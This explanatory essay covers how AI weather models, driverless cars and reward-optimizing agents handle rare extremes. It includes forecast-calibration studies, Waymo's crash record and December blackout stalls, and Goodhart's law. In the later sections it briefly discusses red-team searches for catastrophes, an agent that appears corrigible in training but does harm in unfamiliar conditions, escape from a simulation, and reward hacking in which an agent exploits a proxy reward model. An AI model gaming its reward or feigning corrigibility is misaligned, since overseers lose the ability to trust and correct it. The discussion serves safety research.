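The Dubai storm was a regional gray swan. Between 20° and 50° north, the training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more. Around Dubai, wind and humidity were each within the range of earlier data, but they combined to produce a new extreme in the flow of moisture from the south. The team also examined which parts of the map influenced the forecasts and trained the models further on altered data. Both analyses pointed to translocation, and the team found no evidence of extrapolation.

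This evidence is weaker than the cyclone experiment's, because the team lacked the resources to retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without similar storms. The Dubai storm is also a single case, and ECMWF's physics-based model forecast it well too. Translocation doesn't always succeed, either. The models forecast some events poorly even though those events fall within the tail of the global data, partly because such events are rare and partly because neural networks have trouble learning fine spatial detail.

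### Why squared error mutes extremes

In April 2026 Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published a worldwide comparison, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken and by how much, especially for heat records. Most of the AI models were deterministic, which means they give a single forecast rather than a range of possibilities. The study compared them with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model.

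Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied in October that these two kinds of forecast aim at different things. Engineers train deterministic AI models to minimize the squared error. If the temperature Y is uncertain and the model forecasts m, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − m)².

The variance of Y does not depend on the forecast, so the best choice of m is the mean, E[Y].

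Suppose tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 32°C and a 20% chance of being 42°C, and the local record is 38°C. Forecasting the mean, 34°C, gives an expected squared error of 16, while forecasting 42°C gives 80. A model perfectly trained to minimise squared error will therefore forecast 34°C, even though there is a 20% chance of a record and the high will not be 34°C. Averaging also makes storms look weaker in forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, with winds of 40 metres per second in the town it strikes and 10 in the other, the mean forecast is 25 for both.

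HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can overshoot or miss an extreme, but its forecasts do not shrink towards the mean. On record-breaking days, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in more than 80% of cases. Averaging therefore reduces extremes in physics-based models too.

Judging forecasts only on record-breaking days introduces another distortion. In the example, somebody who forecasts 42°C every day has no error on those days, although the forecast is useless on the other 80%. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Wessel and colleagues avoid it by fixing the temperature threshold in advance and scoring every day, including days when a model predicted a record that didn't happen.

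Their objection explains some of the earlier evidence, but not the removal experiment. All the versions of FourCastNet in that experiment used the same training method, and those trained on strong cyclones did forecast Category 5 storms, though the forecasts tended to be somewhat too weak. Smoothing therefore cannot explain the difference between the versions. Smoothing also harms anyone who plans around a single number, since a hospital that reads "34°C" will not prepare for record heat.

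An AI model's errors on unusual storms do not always grow with rarity. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the deterministic AI model Pangu-Weather with the IFS on the paths of 104 cyclones. Pangu's average error was 13.5% smaller than the IFS's on the 83 ordinary cyclones and 9.4% larger on the 14 that turned suddenly. On the 7 that looped, the rarest kind, its error was 32.9% smaller. These samples are too small to prove much, but they suggest that the cause of a storm's odd path matters more than how often such paths occur. On one sudden-turning typhoon, Khanun, Pangu did worse than the physics-based models. It did better on average than human forecasters, but that advantage had disappeared by the fifth day.

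### Measuring tail calibration

A probabilistic model produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, instead of a single number. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed 38°C, the forecast probability of exceeding 38°C is 20%. Wessel and colleagues compared the IFS ensemble with two probabilistic AI models from Google, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, using forecasts of land temperatures up to five days ahead throughout 2022.

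WeatherNext2 learns by minimizing the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades the whole ensemble. With X and X′ as two independent draws from the forecast and y as the actual temperature, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second offsets the penalty this places on spread-out forecasts. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, a forecast with the correct 80:20 odds scores 1.6 on average, while the best single-number forecast, 32°C, scores 2.0. This training rewards a model for keeping the possibility of a record in its forecast.

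Tail calibration needs its own test, which has two conditions. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the temperature stays below a high threshold t. First, extremes must occur as often as the forecasts imply:

P(Y ≥ t) = E[1 − F(t)].

If a model's daily probabilities of exceeding 38°C add up to 10 over a summer, about 10 days should exceed 38°C. The occurrence ratio is the observed number of days divided by the forecast number. It is 1 for a calibrated model and would be 1.5 if 15 days exceeded 38°C.

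Second, the forecast must be right about how far the temperature goes above the threshold. On each day with y above t, one calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the position of the actual temperature within the part of the forecast above t. A value of 0.9 means that the forecast put nine-tenths of its probability above t below the temperature that occurred. Over many such days the values should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, extremes are hotter than the forecasts allow.

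Wessel and colleagues counted a heat record whenever the temperature at a location exceeded its 1979–2017 maximum for the same month and hour. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a statistical correction based on its past errors, since weather services routinely make such corrections.

| Heat records, 2022 | WeatherNext2 | WeatherGen | IFS ensemble | Corrected IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
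| Records above every ensemble member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 39–45% | 9–16% |
| Observed records divided by forecast records, 3 days ahead | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| Improvement in Brier score over the IFS ensemble, 3 days ahead | 24% | 21% | – | 14% |

Records occurred 48% more often than the IFS ensemble implied. Both AI models were close to calibrated, and the second condition also held well for them. The corrected IFS missed as few records as WeatherNext2, but only by forecasting far too many, which shows why one measure isn't enough. WeatherNext2 has 64 members and the IFS ensemble has 50, which gives WeatherNext2 a few more chances to reach a record, but the difference is too small to explain the gap between them.

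For example, every member of the IFS ensemble forecast too low a temperature for the July 2022 heatwave in London, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. But the AI models, WeatherGen in particular, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

These results depend on which dataset is treated as the true temperature. The main comparison uses ECMWF's operational analysis, which is its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Both AI models had received extra training on such analyses. The operational analysis contains 795,818 record temperatures for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records in forecasts three days ahead.

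Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both datasets draw on their measurements. At 5,778 stations, the AI models again did better, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. The figure of 9–17% applies to averages over map squares about 25 km wide, so a person at a particular spot should expect forecasts to miss records much more often.

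The study covers only one year and only temperature, which varies more smoothly than rain or wind. A global occurrence ratio near 1 can also hide regional errors that cancel out. In Australia and the rest of the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, WeatherGen's Brier score for records was only 1–2% better than the IFS ensemble's.

### Is a local record really new?

These results need not contradict the removal experiment, in which a model failed on storms beyond its training data, because a local record is seldom beyond all the data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, notes in discussing Dubai that an event can be unprecedented in one place but have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training sample.

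The definition of a heat record makes this even more likely. Each maximum applies to one month and one hour, so a midnight record in April may be an ordinary temperature for the same place in July.

Records are also common when many places are counted. In an unchanging climate, any of 40 years is equally likely to be the hottest, so a new year has a 1 in 40 chance of beating a record from the 39 years 1979–2017. The study covers 351,848 land squares, each with 12 monthly records for any given hour. Even without warming, about 106,000 of these records would be broken each year. A model trained on the whole globe over several decades has therefore learned from many heat records, each rare where it occurred.

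The 795,818 records are enough to measure calibration in a single year, but they represent far fewer independent events because one heatwave can break thousands of neighbouring records at once.

The two studies are therefore compatible. FourCastNet failed on storms stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, while most of the heat records probably had similar or hotter counterparts elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues did not count the records that lacked such a counterpart, and they say their results do not rule out a weakness in extrapolation. The better AI models now have the advantage in forecasting local records, which are dangerous whether or not another continent has had something similar. A heatwave hotter than any of its kind on Earth would be a different test, but such events are almost by definition too rare to measure calibration.

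### Cyclones in the right place but too weak

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than temperature because they are rarer and their strongest winds cover a small area. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, on cyclones from 2025. It used log loss to score each ensemble on the probability density assigned to the storm's actual position. FGN beat the IFS ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms. FGN's average log loss was 0.93 lower, so it typically assigned about 2.5 times as much density to the actual position.

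FGN's peak winds were nevertheless too weak for much of the forecast, and so were those of the operational version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen. The IFS ensemble's average peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI ensembles were not well calibrated either. Both AI models are probabilistic, so the use of a single mean forecast cannot fully explain their weak storms.

The AI models' storms may be too weak partly because of the training data. ERA5 understates the maximum winds of cyclones, and the models' storms were similar in strength to those in ERA5 even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses. Although the models made winds too weak and lowest pressures too high, they reproduced the relationship between the two. The rank correlation between a storm's lowest pressure and its strongest wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88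 in the reference data.

If AI models forecast winds that are too weak because of their training data, better data should help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as ordinary atmospheric data. Its developers report that it forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialized regional model, even though its grid is far coarser. The error is therefore a fault of particular AI models, and developers can apparently correct it when records of strong storms exist.

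The 90% figure also has limits. Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms known to have reached hurricane strength, so the test did not penalize forecasts of cyclones that never formed. The position score covers only ensemble members in which software could find the storm, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 53 storms because it found them in too few members. They did not remove strong storms from the training data, so the result does not measure extrapolation.

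### Generating the missing storms

When the record contains no suitable storm anywhere, researchers can try to generate one. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model called StormGen on ten years of hourly rainfall over southeast Texas. It takes the first hours of a storm and a description of the desired storm, such as its duration and peak rainfall, and generates the rest of the storm.

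Researchers tested StormGen on unseen extremes by withholding from its training data the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each storm from its opening rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and the actual peak. For Harvey, the researchers supplied one hour of rain and generated 64 continuations. The median continuation produced 268 mm of rain over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, compared with a reference figure of 168 mm, and a tenth of the continuations exceeded about 460 mm.

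StormGen's task was easier than FourCastNet's, although this result looks like the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed to achieve. The researchers instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, but they defined "extreme" from the training data and withheld Harvey's duration and intensity. FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that an extreme storm was coming. StormGen's median for Harvey was also about 60% too high, in line with its general tendency to generate long, wet storms, so its output may reflect the instruction more than an understanding of the storm.

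The preprint is unfinished in places. It claims that generated storms fill gaps in the range of floods that planners consider, but that test used altered historical rainfall in place of generated storms, and the introduction and main text give different results. The withheld-storm test is more useful because it shows that a model can produce storms beyond its training examples on request. This helps engineers test drainage systems, but it does not show how likely such a storm is.

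*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts from a real storm and searches for small changes in the starting conditions that would have made it much worse. It uses NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with learned corrections and makes it possible to calculate how each change affects the outcome. Hurricane Fiona went north to Canada in 2022, but after 1,000 rounds of adjustment the simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. The simulated storm's pressure fell to 919 hPa, well below Sandy's 940 hPa.

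None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to this outcome, so it is probably very unlikely, though the method does not show how unlikely. Its map is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and it is unclear how much that affects the result.

An agent deciding how much protection to buy needs to know both what an extreme would look like and how often it occurs. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) estimated such frequencies by combining an AI model with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They started 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July, aiming to produce extreme week-long heat waves in early August. At intervals, they used the AI model to forecast how hot each simulation was likely to become, then copied the promising ones and stopped many of the others.

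Copying would exaggerate the probability of a heat wave if every simulation counted equally, so the method gives the copies less weight. If it splits one simulation into four, each copy counts for a quarter. The total weight of the simulations that reach a heat wave then estimates its probability. A poor AI forecast wastes computing time by favouring the wrong simulations, but PlaSim still generates the weather, and the weights still correct for the copying.

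With 400 simulations, the combined method gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years when checked against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs. Without the AI guidance, 400 ordinary runs gave accurate frequencies only for heat waves as rare as about once in 50 years. The AI model alone, trained on 100 years of PlaSim data and run 50,000 times, gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves that occur about once a decade.

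A model can therefore forecast the coming days usefully and still be wrong about how often extremes occur over the long run. A three-day forecast starts from an atmosphere that may already show the conditions for a heat wave, but people planning for the next 20 years cannot use such signs. The combined method can estimate the long-run frequencies only where a trustworthy simulator exists. Its figures are accurate for PlaSim, but Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely PlaSim's rare heat waves match those in the real climate.

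## Driverless cars and rare events on the road

Driverless cars are learned agents already on public roads, and their most serious failures are rare events in the sense used here, because even a large fleet's data contain few of them. In the United States, people drive roughly 100 million miles for every death on the road. A driverless car could cause deaths at ten times that rate and still cover several million miles without killing anyone. Nobody can therefore check a driverless car against fatal crashes as quickly as forecasters can check a weather model against the thousands of weather records broken each year.

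### How many miles would prove a car safe

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and that each mile carries the same independent chance p of one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that the record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

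p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's probability is about 3/n after n trials without the event. For example, a surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can claim only that her patients' death rate is probably below 1%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover in 12.5 years. A single death on the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

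Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove driverless cars safe before they went on sale. Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, drives over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take more than 40 years.

The calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But Waymo keeps updating its software and moving into new cities. A million miles driven by last year's version on quiet streets are weaker evidence about this year's version on a freeway.

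### Whether human drivers have more experience

One reply in the 2022 argument was that humans handle rare events badly too. Human drivers do have little direct experience of fatal crashes. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) equates 220 million miles with over 250 human lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles each. At the average death rate, about one driver in 100 has a fatal crash in that distance. A driver who retires without one has shown only that her rate is probably below 340 deaths per 100 million miles, by the rule of three, which is more than 300 times the average.

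A fleet gathers experience much faster than a single driver. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, a person has about an 8% chance of encountering it in a lifetime, while Waymo's cars encounter it every two or three weeks. Engineers can then use one car's recording to train the software in all of them.

People learn to drive safely more from near misses and traffic laws than from fatal crashes. Those laws reflect many thousands of other people's deaths. Drivers also know a lot about the world beyond driving. For example, someone who has never met an elephant on the road still knows that it is heavy and may charge.

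### Producing rare events for training

Ordinary driving gives a learner little practice at danger, because so few moments matter for safety. In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a method called dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones. If uneventful moments contribute nothing to the quantity the learner is estimating, then

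average over all moments = share of critical moments × average over critical moments.

The learner can therefore study only critical moments, which greatly reduces the noise, and correct for their rarity afterwards. Lancelin and colleagues made a similar correction when they weighted their copied heat waves. Feng and Liu's team used the method to train simulated drivers around a car under test. These drivers learned when a manoeuvre such as cutting in would best expose a weakness in the car. The method works only if engineers can tell which moments are critical.

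A simulator can also create events that no car has recorded. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. The Waymo model generates what a car's cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) would register in a tornado, on a flooded street or in front of an elephant. Its knowledge of such events comes from other people's videos, so this is a visual version of the reply that a model can learn from records.

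Engineers can rerun a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the road layout, the other traffic and the traffic lights, describe a new scene in words, or convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Waymo's announcement contains no figures on how much simulated practice improves driving, or on how closely a car's behaviour in a generated flood matches its behaviour in a real one.

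### Searching for catastrophes

Even with a simulator that can generate almost anything, engineers must choose which events to generate. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approach called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once, such as a car speeding up to 65 miles per hour on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. The approach relies on an oracle, a person or system that examines a record of what the agent observed and did, and decides whether it was catastrophic. There is no time to consult the oracle while the car is driving, but the oracle can judge invented records as well as real ones, so training can begin before the car reaches a road.

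With unlimited computing power, engineers could run the agent in every possible environment. Whenever they found a catastrophic record, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. This search would take exponentially long, so Christiano suggested replacing it with a red team, an opponent rewarded for inventing situations in which the agent fails. The agent starts a real episode only after the red team has lost N games in a row. By the rule of three, this shows that a red team that keeps playing the same way wins less than about 3/N of the time. This limit doesn't apply to situations the red team doesn't invent.

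The approach also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment, which one critic called a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only by outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does, for example when a bridge collapses onto a parked car. Christiano's definition avoids this problem by counting a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. The critic replied that someone must still explain how an oracle would recognize a terrible decision, and that the training would then cover only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen.

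The same critic doubted that agents need this training at all, arguing that even a fairly weak agent would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice if it was corrigible, meaning that it let people correct it. Another participant answered that an agent might seem corrigible in training and then do harm in unfamiliar conditions, so making it corrigible may require training on the worst cases. The critic agreed that this made sense.

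*Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor's, uses a bandit problem to work out how much time a directed search can save. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options, or "arms", whose payoffs it doesn't know. For a car, each arm would be a complete way of driving. During a safe exploration phase, the learner may try arms that cause catastrophes, because these happen only in simulation or in front of human reviewers. It must then choose one arm to use in the real world.

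Random testing takes about three million trials without a failure to rule out an arm that fails in one situation in a million. Taylor's model instead lets the learner draw situations from a guess about where each arm's catastrophes lie. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning it gives every dangerous situation at least 1/a of the weight that a perfect guess would. If an arm always fails in its dangerous situations, each draw has a chance of at least 1/a of exposing it, however rarely those situations occur on the road. With a = 100, about 300 trials without a failure can replace the three million. The bound in the post is looser and grows with the square of a, though its developers thought they could improve it.

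The post admits that a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every situation may be very hard to find. The learner must also know how often each kind of situation occurs in use, and the exploration phase is safe only if the agent can't escape from the simulation. Escape is of little concern with a driverless taxi, but the quality of the guess matters because the learner will never draw a situation to which the guess gives no weight.

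### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's newest statistics cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. A count of 3 is very uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% range, about 9, would be a reduction of 85%.

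The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo weights the human figures towards the districts where its taxis drive most, and raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for crashes not reported to the police. The comparison leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow. Waymo compiled the figures itself, but the method has passed peer review and anyone can download the data.

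Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard, and the published totals don't show how many deaths there were.

The cars' low injury rate is nevertheless good evidence that they handle many dangers that are rare for one driver but common for a fleet, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. But crash statistics do not capture harm that occurs without a collision, such as a taxi holding up a fire engine for ten minutes.

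### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, 829 of its cars drove in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. A Waymo director said at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that the cars had few problems at first but sent more requests as the blackout went on into the evening. The remote workers fell behind, and cars stood waiting in the road. *San Francisco leaders press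 Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

The emergency services then had trouble reaching Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times in total. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cited three reports of driverless cars directly affecting the fire department's response.

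An invented example shows why smaller outages gave so little warning. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every eight hours, and each request takes a worker one minute to answer. That makes 100 requests an hour, and five workers can answer 300. If the requests are independent, the hourly total typically varies by about √100, or 10, so the workers almost never fall behind. In a small outage, 50 of the cars might send four requests an hour each. With the other 750 at their usual rate, the total is about 294, and the workers can just keep up. If all 800 cars send four an hour, 3,200 requests arrive and the queue grows by 2,900 every hour, although each car sends requests at the same rate as the affected cars did in the small outage.

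Correlation can be costly even when the average number of failures stays the same. Let N cars each have a probability p of getting stuck, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the number of stuck cars is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck, eight get stuck on average, whatever the correlation between them. The standard deviation is 2.8 if they get stuck independently, but about 25 if the correlation ρ is 0.1. The average rate per car, which is the usual safety statistic, is the same in both cases.

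Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, put more weight on the cars. He distinguished a car that pauses in traffic while it waits for help from one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place to stop. More remote workers would have shortened the queue, but even a long queue would have been less dangerous if the cars had pulled over first.

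Human drivers also got stuck that evening, and the city's rail services had to cut back. But a human driver at a dark junction doesn't depend on an answer from an office that hundreds of others are contacting at once.

### Identical mistakes and unfinished repairs

Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake in the same place. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reported that two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same truck within minutes of each other, which led to the company's first recall in February 2024. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. If each car had a one in 1,000 chance of this error and the errors were independent, the chance of all three making it would be one in a billion. But because the cars share software, the first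 error makes the others much more likely.

Shared software should make repairs easier too, since one update can correct every car, but the record is mixed. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 federal regulators opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars because most of the violations had come after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

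Freeways have given Waymo more trouble. When it began offering freeway rides in November 2025, its co-chief executive said that "the edge cases are different" there, and an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo paused the service the following May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software had failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, after the incident with three cars and another in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that both incidents followed the company's attempts to fix the problem.

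Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed two more recalls. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The other concerns hand signals from police and follows a collision in which something briefly hid the officer from the car, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal agencies are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

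These failures don't contradict the good injury figures. The injury comparison covers surface streets, but the construction problem arose on freeways, where Waymo has driven far less. Waymo's crashes per million miles are also falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Which rare events simulation reaches

Simulation is most useful for events that affect one car at a time, that somebody can describe, and that have a recognizable right response. A truck facing the wrong way meets all three conditions. Engineers can simulate it without real examples, and an oracle can easily check whether the car stopped in time.

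The freeway failures show that describing an event in general terms isn't enough, since Waymo's staff had named construction and police activity before the first public ride. Flooding also caused failures after it had been anticipated. The World Model could generate a flooded street in February 2026, yet in May Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The company may not have trained the cars on enough such scenes, or the generated water may have differed from real water in an important way. In Taylor's terms, a guess about danger has to give weight to particular layouts of cones and depths of water, and a list of categories can leave out most of these.

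A simulation of one car at one dark junction would probably have missed the December failure, since the cars could cross such junctions. The simulation would have needed hundreds of cars, the remote workers and the emergency hotline. Adding these is technically easy, and the queue calculation above takes only a few lines, but someone must first think to treat the remote workers' office as part of the driving system.

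A simulator also doesn't show how often to expect a citywide blackout. The fleet's miles help little with this, because 829 cars in one blackout still record only one blackout. Some safeguards can work even in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Under rules that California adopted in 2026, emergency officials can order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports. This works only if the cars can still move.

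## Rewards that fail at extreme values, and agents that chase them

A driverless car meets rare events by chance, but an agent that searches for the highest reward moves towards them. Engineers often can't write down exactly what they want from an agent, so they train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an output, and use its scores as a proxy for the true goal.

Suppose people have rated 10,000 outputs to train the reward model. The agent then generates a million more outputs of the same kind and keeps the one with the highest score. About 100 of the million will score higher than every training example, and there is a 99% chance that the agent keeps one of these. Although the million outputs as a whole resemble the training data, the one the agent keeps is very likely to have a score so high that nobody has compared the reward model with human judgement there.

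### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy breaks its connection with the goal. They call the simplest one regressional Goodhart. It follows from the equation

proxy = true value + error.

A high proxy score usually reflects both a high true value and a lucky error, so choosing by the proxy also selects for luck. Take an employer who tests job applicants whose skill is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The test adds an independent normal error, also with a standard deviation of 10. Then

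expected skill = 50 + (score − 50) × 10² / (10² + 10²).

The top scorer among 1,000 applicants will typically score about 96, but her expected skill is only about 73. Every inexact proxy produces a gap like this. The gap here is fairly harmless, because the employer can calculate it in advance and the top scorer is still the best person to hire.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to conditions in which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose that x kilograms of fertilizer raise a field's yield by x − x²/200 sacks, and that a farmer has tried only amounts up to 10 kilograms. Within that range, a straight line that predicts one extra sack per kilogram fits well. At 10 kilograms it predicts 10 extra sacks, and the true gain is 9.5. A program that maximizes the predicted yield will recommend as much fertilizer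 as the farmer can buy. At 200 kilograms the line predicts 200 extra sacks, but the true gain is zero.

The other cause is a change of regime, where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. A model that perfectly predicts damage from measured wind in ordinary weather will then fail in a hurricane. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones was an extrapolation error of this type, although nobody was optimizing for strong storms. An optimizer makes such errors common because it selects the cases in which they occur.

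Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect the money.

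### Heavy-tailed errors

The employer's discount was mild because the test errors followed a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Suppose instead that a fault in the test sometimes adds points, and that the chance it adds more than r points is 100/r² for any r above 10. Among a million applicants, the largest error is typically around 10,000 points, while the highest skill is about 99. The top scorer is then almost certainly someone of ordinary skill, and the employer would do just as well by hiring at random.

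Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of outputs whose proxy exceeds a threshold falls back to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit.

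Optimizing a proxy can even produce a worse-than-average result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the proxy's error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values, so a higher score in that range predicts a worse outcome.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers know that reward models are unreliable far from their training data, so they usually penalize an agent for moving away from its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training begins with a base model and raises its expected reward, minus a penalty for how far its outputs have drifted from the base model's. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model produces output x with probability Q(x) and the trained model produces it with probability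 P(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical. Turning a fair coin into one that lands heads 60% of the time costs 0.02 nats. Training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL,

and a larger β keeps the model closer to its base.

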